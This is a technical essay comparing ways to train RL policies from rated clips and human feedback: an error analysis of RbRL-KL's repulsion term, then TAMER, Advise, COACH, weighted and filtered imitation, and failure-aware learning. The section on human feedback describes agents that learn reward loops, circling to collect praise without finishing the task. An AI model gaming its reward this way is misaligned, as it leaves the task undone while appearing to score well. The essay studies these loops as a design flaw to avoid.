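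The trace and the logarithm, which compare the spread of the two distributions, have their normal signs, so the minus sign in front makes them attractive. If a class has the same mean as the policy but a variance of 4, against the policy's 1, true repulsion would reduce the policy's variance, whereas the printed update raises it towards 4. If followed exactly, the equations move the policy's average behaviour away from the failures but its spread towards theirs.

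The minus sign would be correct in a loss that training minimises, and programs for PPO usually do minimise a loss. Wu and colleagues may have run a correct program and made the mistakes when writing it up. Their expanded formula for four classes contains another slip, since it leaves out the gradient symbol and so subtracts plain numbers from a vector. The program could have done any of three things:

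| What the program did | Effect on the policy's mean | Effect of the spread terms |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the standard KL divergence | Away from the failures | Away from the failures' spread |
| Followed the printed equations exactly | Away from the failures | Towards the failures' spread |
| Used the printed update with the standard KL formula | Towards the failures | Towards the failures' spread |

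The code would show which of these Wu and colleagues ran, but neither version of the paper links to it. Co-author Devin White's GitHub page (Dev1nW) lists the official code for the original RbRL but none for RbRL2.0 or RbRL-KL. Wu and colleagues report higher scores than RbRL in most of their comparisons, but an outsider can't confirm that pushing the policy away from failures caused the improvement.

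Even the correct version has the side effect that the policy can raise its divergence from a class by becoming less varied, without changing its average behaviour. In the worked example, halving the policy's variance to 0.5 raises the divergence from the "very bad" class from 2 to about 4.15, although the mean stays at 0. This happens because the clips come first in the formula, so behaviour found in the clips but not in the policy adds heavily to the divergence. Wu and colleagues want the term to make the agent explore new areas, but a narrower policy explores less.

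### How the push reaches the policy

Training with this loss also requires the gradient of the divergence, which is how much the divergence changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they compute it. To fit the policy's Gaussian, a program runs the policy and averages the recorded states and actions. Automatic differentiation software treats these records as constants. If the program passed them directly to the KL formula, the gradient would be zero and the method would be RbRL without the push.

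The parameters affect the averages by changing which trajectories occur. The policy gradient can account for this. If x is the value of the feature in a run, then the gradient of the policy's mean is the average of x times the gradient of the run's log-probability. In the worked example, with the variances held at 1, the gradient of the whole repulsion term comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,2.25\,x\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\big]$$

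This has the same form as the reward term in the printed update, with 2.25x in place of the return. A run with x = 1 gets a bonus of 2.25, and a run with x = -1 gets a penalty of the same size. The graded push is therefore an extra reward that the program recalculates for every batch from the positions of the policy and the classes, which makes shaping the policy and shaping the reward less distinct than their names suggest. But the extra reward comes directly from the rated clips, so it doesn't inherit the reward model's errors.

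Programmers often get this kind of gradient wrong. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) examine language-model training, which usually aims to keep the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy small. Programmers commonly sample text from the policy, estimate the divergence from the sample, and differentiate the estimate. Tang and Munos show that for the simplest estimate, this gradient averages to zero, so it adds only noise. In a small test, the divergence rose when it should have fallen, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Another popular estimate gives the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped.

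They also show that summing a separate gradient for each word fragment misses how early choices affect later ones. The same would apply to Walker, where one badly placed foot changes every later state. A program that passed the gradient through each action but treated the states as fixed would miss that effect.

Comparing actions state by state, as *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* does, would simplify the calculation because the policy network gives its action probabilities directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the simulator. Applied to rated clips, this would test whether the policy would now act as the agent did in the same posture. RbRL-KL instead compares overall distributions of states and actions, so a policy can increase the distance by reaching different states as well as by acting differently in the same ones.

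### Failures on both sides of success

A single Gaussian can also misrepresent a class badly. Suppose a robot hand should grip an object with a force of 6 newtons. Half of the clips rated "bad" show a grip of 2 newtons, which drops the object, and half show 10 newtons, which crushes it. The mean of the class is 6 newtons, the correct force, although no clip in the class shows it.

A policy that grips at 6.5 newtons is nearly right, but the push on its mean increases the force, moving it towards crushing the object. At 5.5 newtons, the push reduces the force, moving the policy towards dropping the object. The class has a variance of 16. Repulsion with the correct sign would at least make the policy's grip more consistent, which helps if its mean is already right. The spread terms in the printed update would instead draw the policy's variance towards 16, making grips of 2 and 10 newtons common.

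Walker has the same problem if the "very bad" class includes falls forwards and falls backwards, because the average lean of the torso may be close to upright. The older discriminator avoids this problem because it classifies each step separately, so it can learn that grips of 2 and 10 newtons are typical of failures and that a grip of 6 is not. Another remedy is to fit several Gaussians to each class, but the KL divergence between two such mixtures has no exact formula, so a program would have to approximate it. Wu and colleagues cite a paper on these mixtures as their source for the KL divergence.

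Raters could avoid some of these cases by using separate labels for "too weak" and "too strong", but a scale from worst to best only records how bad a behaviour is. Adding more classes to the scale doesn't help, because two opposite mistakes can be equally bad and so belong in the same class.

The method also applies a clip's rating to every step in it. If a "bad" clip of Walker contains 40 sound steps and 10 stumbles, all 50 go into the class's Gaussian, so four-fifths of the behaviour that the policy learns to avoid is sound. Unlike a reward model, a class average can't separate the sound steps from the stumbles. Suppose the torso is upright in the sound steps and leans 20 degrees forward in the stumbles. The average lean is then 4 degrees forward, so a policy that already walks upright is pushed backwards, and only the learned reward can keep it from leaning too far back.

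## The case for treating human feedback as advice about actions

In an older line of research, a person judges single actions as the agent takes them, instead of giving one rating to a whole clip. The person usually has one button for approval and one for disapproval. These researchers interpret "good" as a judgment of the action the agent has just chosen. They conclude that it should change how the agent chooses actions, and that the agent shouldn't treat it as a reward to collect as often as possible.

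### Collecting praise by walking in circles

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flower bed. She praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the flowers. A dog trying to maximize its praise minus its scolding could walk almost to the door, cut back through the flowers, and start along the path again. If each lap brought more praise than scolding, the dog would score higher by circling forever than by going inside.

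Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people give feedback like this. They showed 39 people single moves by simulated dogs and asked them to respond to each with anything from a mild shock (-1) to treats (+1). Over a six-step lap of the path and flower bed, 36 of the 39 gave more reward than punishment, with an average total of +1.20. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. When it walked the lap on the last day, the average total was +0.67, and 24 people's totals were positive.

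These results partly support the view that feedback judges actions. In the first experiment, 17 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised almost any move that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so they seem to have judged where the dog was more than what it did. Only one person gave feedback that suited a learner trying to maximise its total reward.

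The loops can ruin training. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used models of 19 people's feedback on mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Agents were trained to maximise the predicted feedback, with feedback t steps ahead weighted by γ<sup>t</sup>. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. The 19 people had originally trained agents that ignored future feedback, which may have made the results worse. But performance also fell as γ rose in a second study, where people trained agents that used the γ under test. In that study, 86.6% of the trainers created at least one profitable loop.

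The underlying cause is that people praise more than they criticise. Of 46 trainers in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative. If a loop brings an average reward of 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 - 0.99), or 50, which may be more than the agent can get by reaching the goal.

A designer can keep feedback as a reward and still avoid the loops. One way is to add reward for each rise in a fixed score, such as closeness to the house, and subtract the same amount for each fall, so that the rewards cancel over a lap. But Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that infrequent or inconsistent human feedback can prevent this cancellation. Knox and Stone instead sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let it count the feedback it received afterwards. Reaching the goal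 then no longer ended the praise, and in a small grid world their agents learned well even with γ at 0.99. Agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby states still had trouble with excess praise.

The objection is weaker against a reward fitted to rated clips. A rater who sees a whole lap can give it a low rating even if most of its steps look fine. And if every episode has the same length, the agent can't earn more reward by prolonging the episode.

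### Choosing the action a person would approve of

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoids loops by not adding up feedback over time. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how a person would respond to action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This relies on the trainer having already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. At the door, the dog compares "go in" with "turn back" and ignores any praise it could earn on another lap.

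When actions come quickly, TAMER also has to determine which one the person was rating. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone could respond, so TAMER spread the feedback from each button press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines, while most competing algorithms had cleared none or almost none. But the agents' performance peaked far below that of the best competing algorithms, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games of training.

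*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the reward, because the agent maximises predicted feedback. Knox and Stone describe the feedback as a direct label on behaviour. The two descriptions are compatible, since a reward that the agent never sums over time works like a judgement of the action. But the trainer has to micromanage, because praise for reaching a goal can't teach the agent the steps that lead there.

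### Should feedback change the reward or the choice?

Many tasks have their own reward, and human feedback can then speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compared four ways to combine the feedback with the task's reward. In the table, R is the task's reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and β sets the strength of the feedback.

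| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ(s, a) to R |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ(s, a) to Q, both when choosing actions and when learning from results |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ(s, a) to Q only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β (at most 1), and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual |

They tested these on mountain car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing did better than either the task reward alone or TAMER alone, over the whole run and at the end. Reward shaping helped on mountain car but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best setting. Q augmentation fell in between. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with the agent's learning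 from results.

Knox and Stone explain that reward shaping guides exploration only indirectly, by distorting the reward, so the agent learns wrong values for its actions. Action biasing leads the agent to the same promising states and lets it learn accurate values there. But their comparison of the methods used only three models of human feedback, one of them trained by an author, so it can't show how the ranking would vary between trainers.

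### Multiplying advice into the policy

Griffith and colleagues gave the name "policy shaping" to a more specific method, in which the agent estimates how likely each action is to be right. Their algorithm, Advise, receives labels of "right" and "wrong" and assumes that each is correct with probability C, the teacher's consistency.

Suppose an action has r labels of "right" and w of "wrong". If the action is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C<sup>r</sup>(1 - C)<sup>w</sup>. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 - C)<sup>r</sup>C<sup>w</sup>. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

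$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{d}}{C^{d}+(1-C)^{d}},\qquad d=r-w$$

When C is 0.9, an action with two more approvals than disapprovals has a probability of about 0.988 of being right, and one with two more disapprovals than approvals has a probability of about 0.012. With a less reliable teacher, whose C is 0.6, the probabilities are closer to even, at about 0.69 and 0.31. When C is 0.5, the labels carry no information.

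The agent also has its own probabilities, which it learns from the task's reward. Advise multiplies the two sets together and rescales the products to sum to one. Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one right action, so approval of one action counts against the others. After rescaling, this amounts to multiplying the agent's own probability for each action by (C/(1 - C))<sup>d</sup> rather than by the formula above. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses that formula instead, which allows several actions to be right.

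The difference can be large. Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions, C is 0.9, and the teacher has labelled only two of the moves.

| Move | Agent's own probability | d | Result if several moves may be right | Result if only one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.40 | -2 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Down | 0.30 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.035 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.023 |
| Right | 0.10 | +2 | 0.279 | 0.941 |

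In both versions, the agent stays further from an action the more the teacher disapproves of it. When only one action can be right, each further disapproval divides the odds of choosing that action over any other by C/(1 - C), which is 9 for the better teacher and 1.5 for the worse one. If the teacher disapproves equally of all four moves, these factors cancel and the agent follows its own preferences.

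The result is a proper probability distribution whenever C is strictly between 0 and 1. A neural-network policy also gives proper distributions, but repeated training on the same bad clip can keep pushing the policy in the same direction. Advise counts each label once and applies the total when the agent chooses an action, so the teacher's influence grows only with new labels.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. That is true of d, but the agent never adds up d along a route, so it gains nothing by going in a loop.

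### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man (four actions) and Frogger (five actions). The scores below show total reward over 300 games relative to the same learner without feedback, which scores 0. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first and the Frogger score second.

| Feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
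|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| After 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| After every action, 55% correct | -0.01 / 0.02 | -0.33 / 0.05 | -0.47 / 0 |

The original table swaps the settings for the second and fourth rows, but the discussion shows which results belong to which settings. Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons and did little harm when feedback was nearly random. In a larger version of Frogger with more than 33,000 states, Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference with their earlier settings.

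The tests by Griffith and colleagues favoured Advise in some ways. They gave it the teacher's true consistency, C, but had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback. Where a state had several right actions, they also added a small penalty to all but one, to match Advise's assumption that each state has only one right action. Underestimating C wasted much of the feedback. Overestimating it sped up learning in these games, but they warn that it can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

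Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 people, who judged moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The agent used these stored judgements, with C set to 0.7, while it learned over 1,000 games. Its average scores on the two boards were 426 and 354 without a teacher, 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher, and 462 and 413 with people. The simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and marked good moves from other strategies as wrong. People recognised several ways of winning, which is a practical reason not to assume that only one action can be right.

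Teachers also gave no response to about 30% of the moves. The agent learned better when it treated silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told to stay silent about poor moves. But the play in the recorded games was better than random, so treating every move in them as good would have helped anyway.

### When feedback depends on how the learner is doing

Advise and TAMER assume that a person's feedback on an action doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that contradicts this. Online participants trained a simulated dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Each participant watched three attempts. In the first two, the dog crossed the forbidden squares ("bad"), took a needlessly long detour ("alright") or took the best permitted route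 ("good"). In the third, it always took the detour.

Participants responded to every step on a scale from -50 to 50. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the responses to the first step of the third attempt, which was identical in all three groups.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. The "bad" group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01). The evidence that that group's average was above zero is weaker (p < 0.05, one-sided). MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part.

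They propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here V is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The advantage of the detour is then about +5 for a dog that nearly always takes the forbidden route, about 0 for one that already takes the detour, and about -3 for one that nearly always takes the best route.

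The experiment matches the first two predictions but not the last. People who had already seen the detour twice gave it the lowest average rating, -18.3, although its advantage would be near zero. They may have been frustrated that their training had no effect. The study is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it measures advantage.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, puts the feedback f straight into the policy gradient:

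$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The constant α sets the size of the update, which is the REINFORCE update with the person's feedback in place of the return minus the baseline. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, because the average update is then the ordinary policy gradient.

With COACH, the trainer sets the zero point between praise and criticism and can raise it as the agent improves. A trainer could praise Walker's clumsy steps while it is still falling over and criticise the same steps once it walks well. RbRL-KL pushes the policy away from "good" clips from the start, even when they would be a great improvement on what the agent currently does. But COACH's moving zero point works only if the feedback is recent, because old praise reflects what was an improvement at the time.

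One of the co-authors used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced part of this failure to TAMER's use of feedback as a target to predict. They first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then rewarded it once for the same thing. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. These trials involved one expert trainer, so they don't show how well COACH works for other people.

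### Uncertain and spoken advice

Advise uses one consistency figure for all of a teacher's labels, although people know some parts of a task better than others. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) let the uncertainty vary with each piece of advice. In their example, a vehicle crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and an adviser rates squares on a scale from -2 to +2. The system then changes the probability of moves that lead into those squares.

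Dagenais and David represent each opinion by belief b, disbelief and uncertainty u, which sum to one, plus a prior probability a. The resulting probability is b + au, so a belief of 0.6, an uncertainty of 0.3 and a prior of 0.25 give 0.675. An adviser who knows nothing has an uncertainty of 1, which leaves the probability at the prior. They report that even uncertain advice substantially improved learning in tests with synthetic and human advisers.

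Other researchers have replaced button presses with language. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) builds on the same multiplication of probabilities. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) derives the advice distribution from sentences, partly in the hope that one sentence will cover many states, unlike a label of "wrong", which applies to one move in one state. For example, "Stay away from the ghost" applies wherever the ghost is.

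A teacher can also use advice to name the right action, which disapproval can't do. If the teacher rejects one of four moves, the agent still has three to choose from. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a comparison by Krening and Feigh in which telling the agent what to do led to shorter training time, better performance and a better user experience than criticising its actions.

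### From single actions to rated clips

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, which works when the same states recur. Walker's states almost never repeat exactly, and its forces can take any value in a range, so nearly every count would stay at zero. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises feedback to new states. On average, their method matched or beat the alternatives, but only in simulation.

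In most of these experiments, the task had its own correct reward, and the person's feedback added new information. In RbRL-KL, the reward model and the push come from the same ratings. The success of action biasing and Advise therefore isn't evidence that using the same ratings twice will help.

Advise would also need a way to divide a clip's rating among its steps. Counting labels across many clips might separate good steps from bad ones, as fitting a reward model can, but only if similar steps recurred. Griffith and colleagues left assigning credit to individual actions for future work.

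## The case for imitating high-rated behaviour and leaving the rest out of the policy loss

A policy can copy a good example, but a bad example only rules something out. Ruling out an action helps much more in Pac-Man, which has four moves, than in Walker, where each action sets six forces. Even if each force had only ten possible levels, there would be a million actions, and marking one as wrong would leave 999,999 others. If exactly one action were right, approving it would provide about 20 bits of information, while disapproving a wrong one would provide about a millionth of a bit.

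Those figures overstate the gap. Neighbouring actions usually have similar results, so one fall is evidence against a whole region of actions. When nearly every action is acceptable, low-rated examples can even be more informative than high-rated ones. A robot crossing a large room has thousands of safe routes, so it mainly needs to know where the walls are.

Imitation also has a natural stopping point. The usual imitation loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the copied action. It falls from 0.69 at a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%, and it can't go below zero. Repulsion reverses the sign, so its loss is -4.6 at 1% and -9.2 at 0.01%, and it keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that this unbounded term can eventually wreck a language model trained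 on stored answers, whereas dropping the negative examples makes training stable.

The contrast is slightly weaker for Walker, because its actions are continuous forces. A policy could keep lowering its imitation loss by concentrating more and more tightly on one copied action, unless the programmer sets a minimum spread. If the spread is fixed, imitation brings the policy's average to the average of the copied actions and stops there, but repulsion still pushes it away from the low-rated actions without limit.

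### From the chance of success to weighted imitation

Imitation can be derived from the goal of doing well. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) linked an early learning procedure to expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. They gave conditions under which an update is guaranteed to raise the average return, even if it changes the parameters a lot. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) restate the argument for policies that learn from feedback in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*.

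Let π(σ) be the probability that the policy produces clip σ, and p(S | σ) the probability that the clip counts as a success. The aim is to maximise the policy's overall chance of success. For any distribution q over clips, the logarithm of that chance splits into two parts:

$$\ln\sum_\sigma \pi(\sigma)\,p(S\mid\sigma)=\sum_\sigma q(\sigma)\ln\frac{\pi(\sigma)\,p(S\mid\sigma)}{q(\sigma)}+D_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

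Here π(· | S) is the distribution of the policy's successful clips. A KL divergence is never negative, so the sum over q is a lower bound on the left-hand side. The algorithm starts from a reference policy and chooses q to make the divergence zero, which Bayes' rule achieves:

$$q(\sigma)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(\sigma)\,p(S\mid\sigma)}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The bound now equals the log of the reference policy's chance of success, so any new policy that raises the bound must also raise the chance of success. With q held fixed, the only part of the bound that depends on the new policy is the average of ln π<sub>θ</sub>(σ) over q. Training therefore minimises

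$$L(\theta)=-\sum_\sigma q(\sigma)\ln\pi_\theta(\sigma)$$

This is ordinary imitation of the reference policy's clips, with each clip weighted by its chance of success. The algorithm can then repeat this step with the new policy as the reference. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) applied a generalisation of Dayan and Hinton's framework to robot control.

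### Four clips at two temperatures

To use ratings, a designer has to decide how a rating r translates into a chance of success. A common choice makes it proportional to e<sup>r/η</sup>, where η is called the temperature. Suppose the reference policy produces four clips equally often, and a rater gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. A policy that fits the weighted clips perfectly would have these probabilities:

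| Rating | Reference policy | New policy, η = 2 | New policy, η = 0.5 | Limit as η approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "very bad" | 25% | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1, "bad" | 25% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 2, "good" | 25% | 27.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 3, "very good" | 25% | 45.5% | 86.5% | 100% |

Each extra point of rating multiplies a clip's weight by e<sup>1/η</sup>, which is 1.65 at the higher temperature and 7.39 at the lower one. As η approaches zero, only the top class counts. As η grows, the weights become equal and the policy copies the reference. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) describes the same two limits for a family of algorithms that weight actions by estimated advantage instead of a rating.

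Every weight is positive, so the loss never pushes the policy away from a clip. The "very bad" clip loses probability only because the other clips pull the policy more strongly. The policy still ends up with the ordering that Wu and colleagues want from their graded push. The KL divergence between a single clip and the policy, with the clip as the first argument, is minus the log of the clip's probability. At η = 2 the divergences are 2.29, 1.79, 1.29 and 0.79, from the lowest-rated clip to the highest, so the policy is closer to each clip than to the one rated below it.

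Equal numbers of clips at each rating are unrealistic early in training. Suppose Walker produces 90 "very bad" clips, 6 "bad", 3 "good" and 1 "very good". At η = 2, the new policy would still assign 80% of its probability to "very bad" behaviour and only 4% to "very good". At η = 0.5, the figures are 13% and 58%, but the 58% comes from a single clip.

Poor clips do further damage when a policy can't represent several separate ways of acting. Hu notes that for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, weighted imitation minimises a weighted squared distance to the actions, so the policy's mean goes to their weighted average. If the robot hand should grip with 6 newtons, but nine poor clips show 2 newtons and only one good clip shows 6, then giving the good clip 7.39 times the weight of a poor one produces an average of 3.8 newtons, which matches none of the clips. Hu's remedies are loss functions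 less sensitive to distant actions, and a sampling scheme that picks good actions more often. Both improved results on a standard set of simulated tasks.

### Keeping the successes and discarding the rest

The simplest remedy is to give poor clips a weight of zero. Language-model developers do this routinely. They have the model attempt a task several times, check each attempt with a program, and train the model to imitate only the attempts that pass. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) were early examples. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) calls imitation of filtered data the predominant approach to supervised fine-tuning of language models and to imitation learning for control.

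Filtered imitation remains common in 2026. *Marathoner* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 40,820 recorded runs, each of which passed every test for its task. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses filtered imitation between two stages of reinforcement learning to transfer what the first stage learned to a fresh model. These systems have a natural pass mark because a program can check the result. A four-class human rating has no natural pass mark, so the designer has to decide whether clips rated "good" are worth copying.

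Filtered imitation is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that imitating the current policy's valid attempts gives the same update direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for valid attempts and 0 for invalid ones. Invalid attempts therefore have no direct effect on the update.

Discarding failed runs also discards the sound steps in them. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, note that filtering removed about 61% of the runs in one large collection of programming attempts. When they checked 20 runs by hand, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. They then trained a language model to copy recorded attempts at fixing software problems:

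| What the model copied | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs, and 5,000 failed runs without the steps that a second model judged harmful | 32.2% |

Copying only the failed runs quadrupled the score, so they evidently contained much worth learning, and pushing the policy away from whole runs would have been wrong for most of their steps. These runs came from a stronger model, so an untrained Walker's falls are unlikely to be as instructive. The last method also beat copying successes alone by only 1.3 percentage points, while changing just the random seed changed the result by 1.1 points on average.

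### Using failures to estimate values

Failures can still inform a policy that copies only successes. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (April 2026), Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed a method for robots that have to reach a target without a map. They argue that a collision shows where danger lies but not which action to take, so collisions should affect the estimated value of states and actions, while the policy loss should include only successful runs.

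Wang and colleagues build this on implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns entirely from stored data. It estimates the advantage A of each action and trains the policy to copy stored actions with weight e<sup>βA</sup>, where they set β to 1. Their version estimates values from both kinds of run but copies actions only from the successful ones. A collision lowers the estimated value of the steps that led up to it. If a successful run passed close to an obstacle in a similar place, its steps there get a lower advantage, and the policy copies them less. If the collision data lower a step's advantage by 1, its weight falls to 37% of what it was.

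The dataset held 200,000 steps, with nine from successful runs for every one from a collision. Wang and colleagues kept collisions to 1.5% of each batch used to estimate values, or about 4 steps in 256, to avoid making the robot too cautious. They tested the policies on 50 tasks in each of three simulated rooms, over three trials.

| Training method | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
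| Values from all runs, policy copies successes | 85.3% | 10.9% |
| Implicit Q-learning on successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Plain imitation of successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Implicit Q-learning on all runs mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |

The ordering fits their argument, but the differences are small. Their method leads the same algorithm trained on successes alone by two percentage points, or about three tasks in 150, and the standard deviations are between 2.5 and 3 points. The gap was wider in the most difficult room, where their method had collisions in 25.3% of tasks and plain imitation had them in 30.7%. Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, and only their method completed the courses without hitting something or getting stuck. They show individual paths for these tests but don't report success rates.

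In the mixed-data version, steps from collisions entered the policy loss with positive weights, so the policy still copied them, though weakly. The poor result is therefore evidence against copying failures, even weakly. Wang and colleagues did not test a policy that was pushed away from failures, so the result is not evidence against repulsion.

The same division of labour would suit rated clips. A reward model could learn from all the ratings, as in RbRL, while the policy copied only clips in the top rating class and gave more weight to the steps that the reward model scored highest.

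### When successes are rare

Filtering leaves little to copy when the policy seldom succeeds. If 1% of attempts succeed, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. If the temperature is low enough for the weights to define a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, a thousand attempts by the old policy give at best about as much statistical precision as 12 samples from the new one, because nearly all the weight falls on the few successful attempts.

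Weaker policies therefore have less to learn from. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, 55.0% of the larger model's attempts earned full credit and called the required tool, compared with 31.7% of the smaller model's. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) leaves out every task on which all attempts failed, partly to keep bad examples out of the training data, so the model learns nothing from the hardest tasks at this stage.

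One solution is to use failures to produce more successes. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent to operate a computer. When an attempt fails, another model finds the first error, and the agent tries again from a state saved just before it, with a description of what went wrong. Only the successful branch goes into the training data. On the hardest tasks, which combined 50 operations across eight applications, restarting from the beginning never succeeded, while this method succeeded 18.7% of the time.

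### Staying near what the policy has already done

Imitation keeps a policy close to the behaviour in its data, even when the data includes many successes. Shu and colleagues show that weighting the stored attempts can only move probability among them, so more passes through the data can't add a better attempt than those recorded. A neural network may generalise to something better, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

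Qin and Springenberg show that filtered imitation maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Such a bound follows from the inequality x ≥ 1 + ln x, where x is how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce a given success. A success that becomes twice as likely has weight 2 in the expected reward and 1.69 in the bound. At ten times as likely, the weights are 10 and 3.30, so the imitation loss increasingly undervalues gains that take the new policy far from the old one.

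Collecting new behaviour loosens the constraint. *WHALE* (2026) has the model make new attempts after each round of updates and trains it to copy those that pass. In the four-clip example, four such rounds at a temperature of 2 would have the same effect as one round at 0.5, and better clips could appear along the way.

Yu and colleagues still found that the gains from imitation levelled off after three rounds. They finished with reinforcement learning, which added about 15 percentage points on each of the two harder benchmarks. Like others in its family, their algorithm makes several attempts at each task, in this case eight, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. A failed attempt in a group with some successes scores below that baseline, so the policy loss now pushes the policy away from failures that the imitation stage had filtered out.

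## The case for learning from both good and bad behaviour within a limit

Training a policy to move away from bad behaviour doesn't specify what it should do instead or how far it should move. Both problems shrink if training also keeps the policy close to a reference policy that already does some things well. The policy can then drop the behaviour people rejected and keep most of the reference policy's other behaviour.

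Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind derive this combination from weighted imitation. Their algorithm, PMPO, adapts an earlier one, MPO, to labels of "preferred" and "dispreferred".

### From copying successes to avoiding failures

Let f(σ) be the chance that clip σ counts as a failure, so its chance of success is 1 - f(σ). Let F be the average of f over everything the reference policy does. Weighted imitation then maximises
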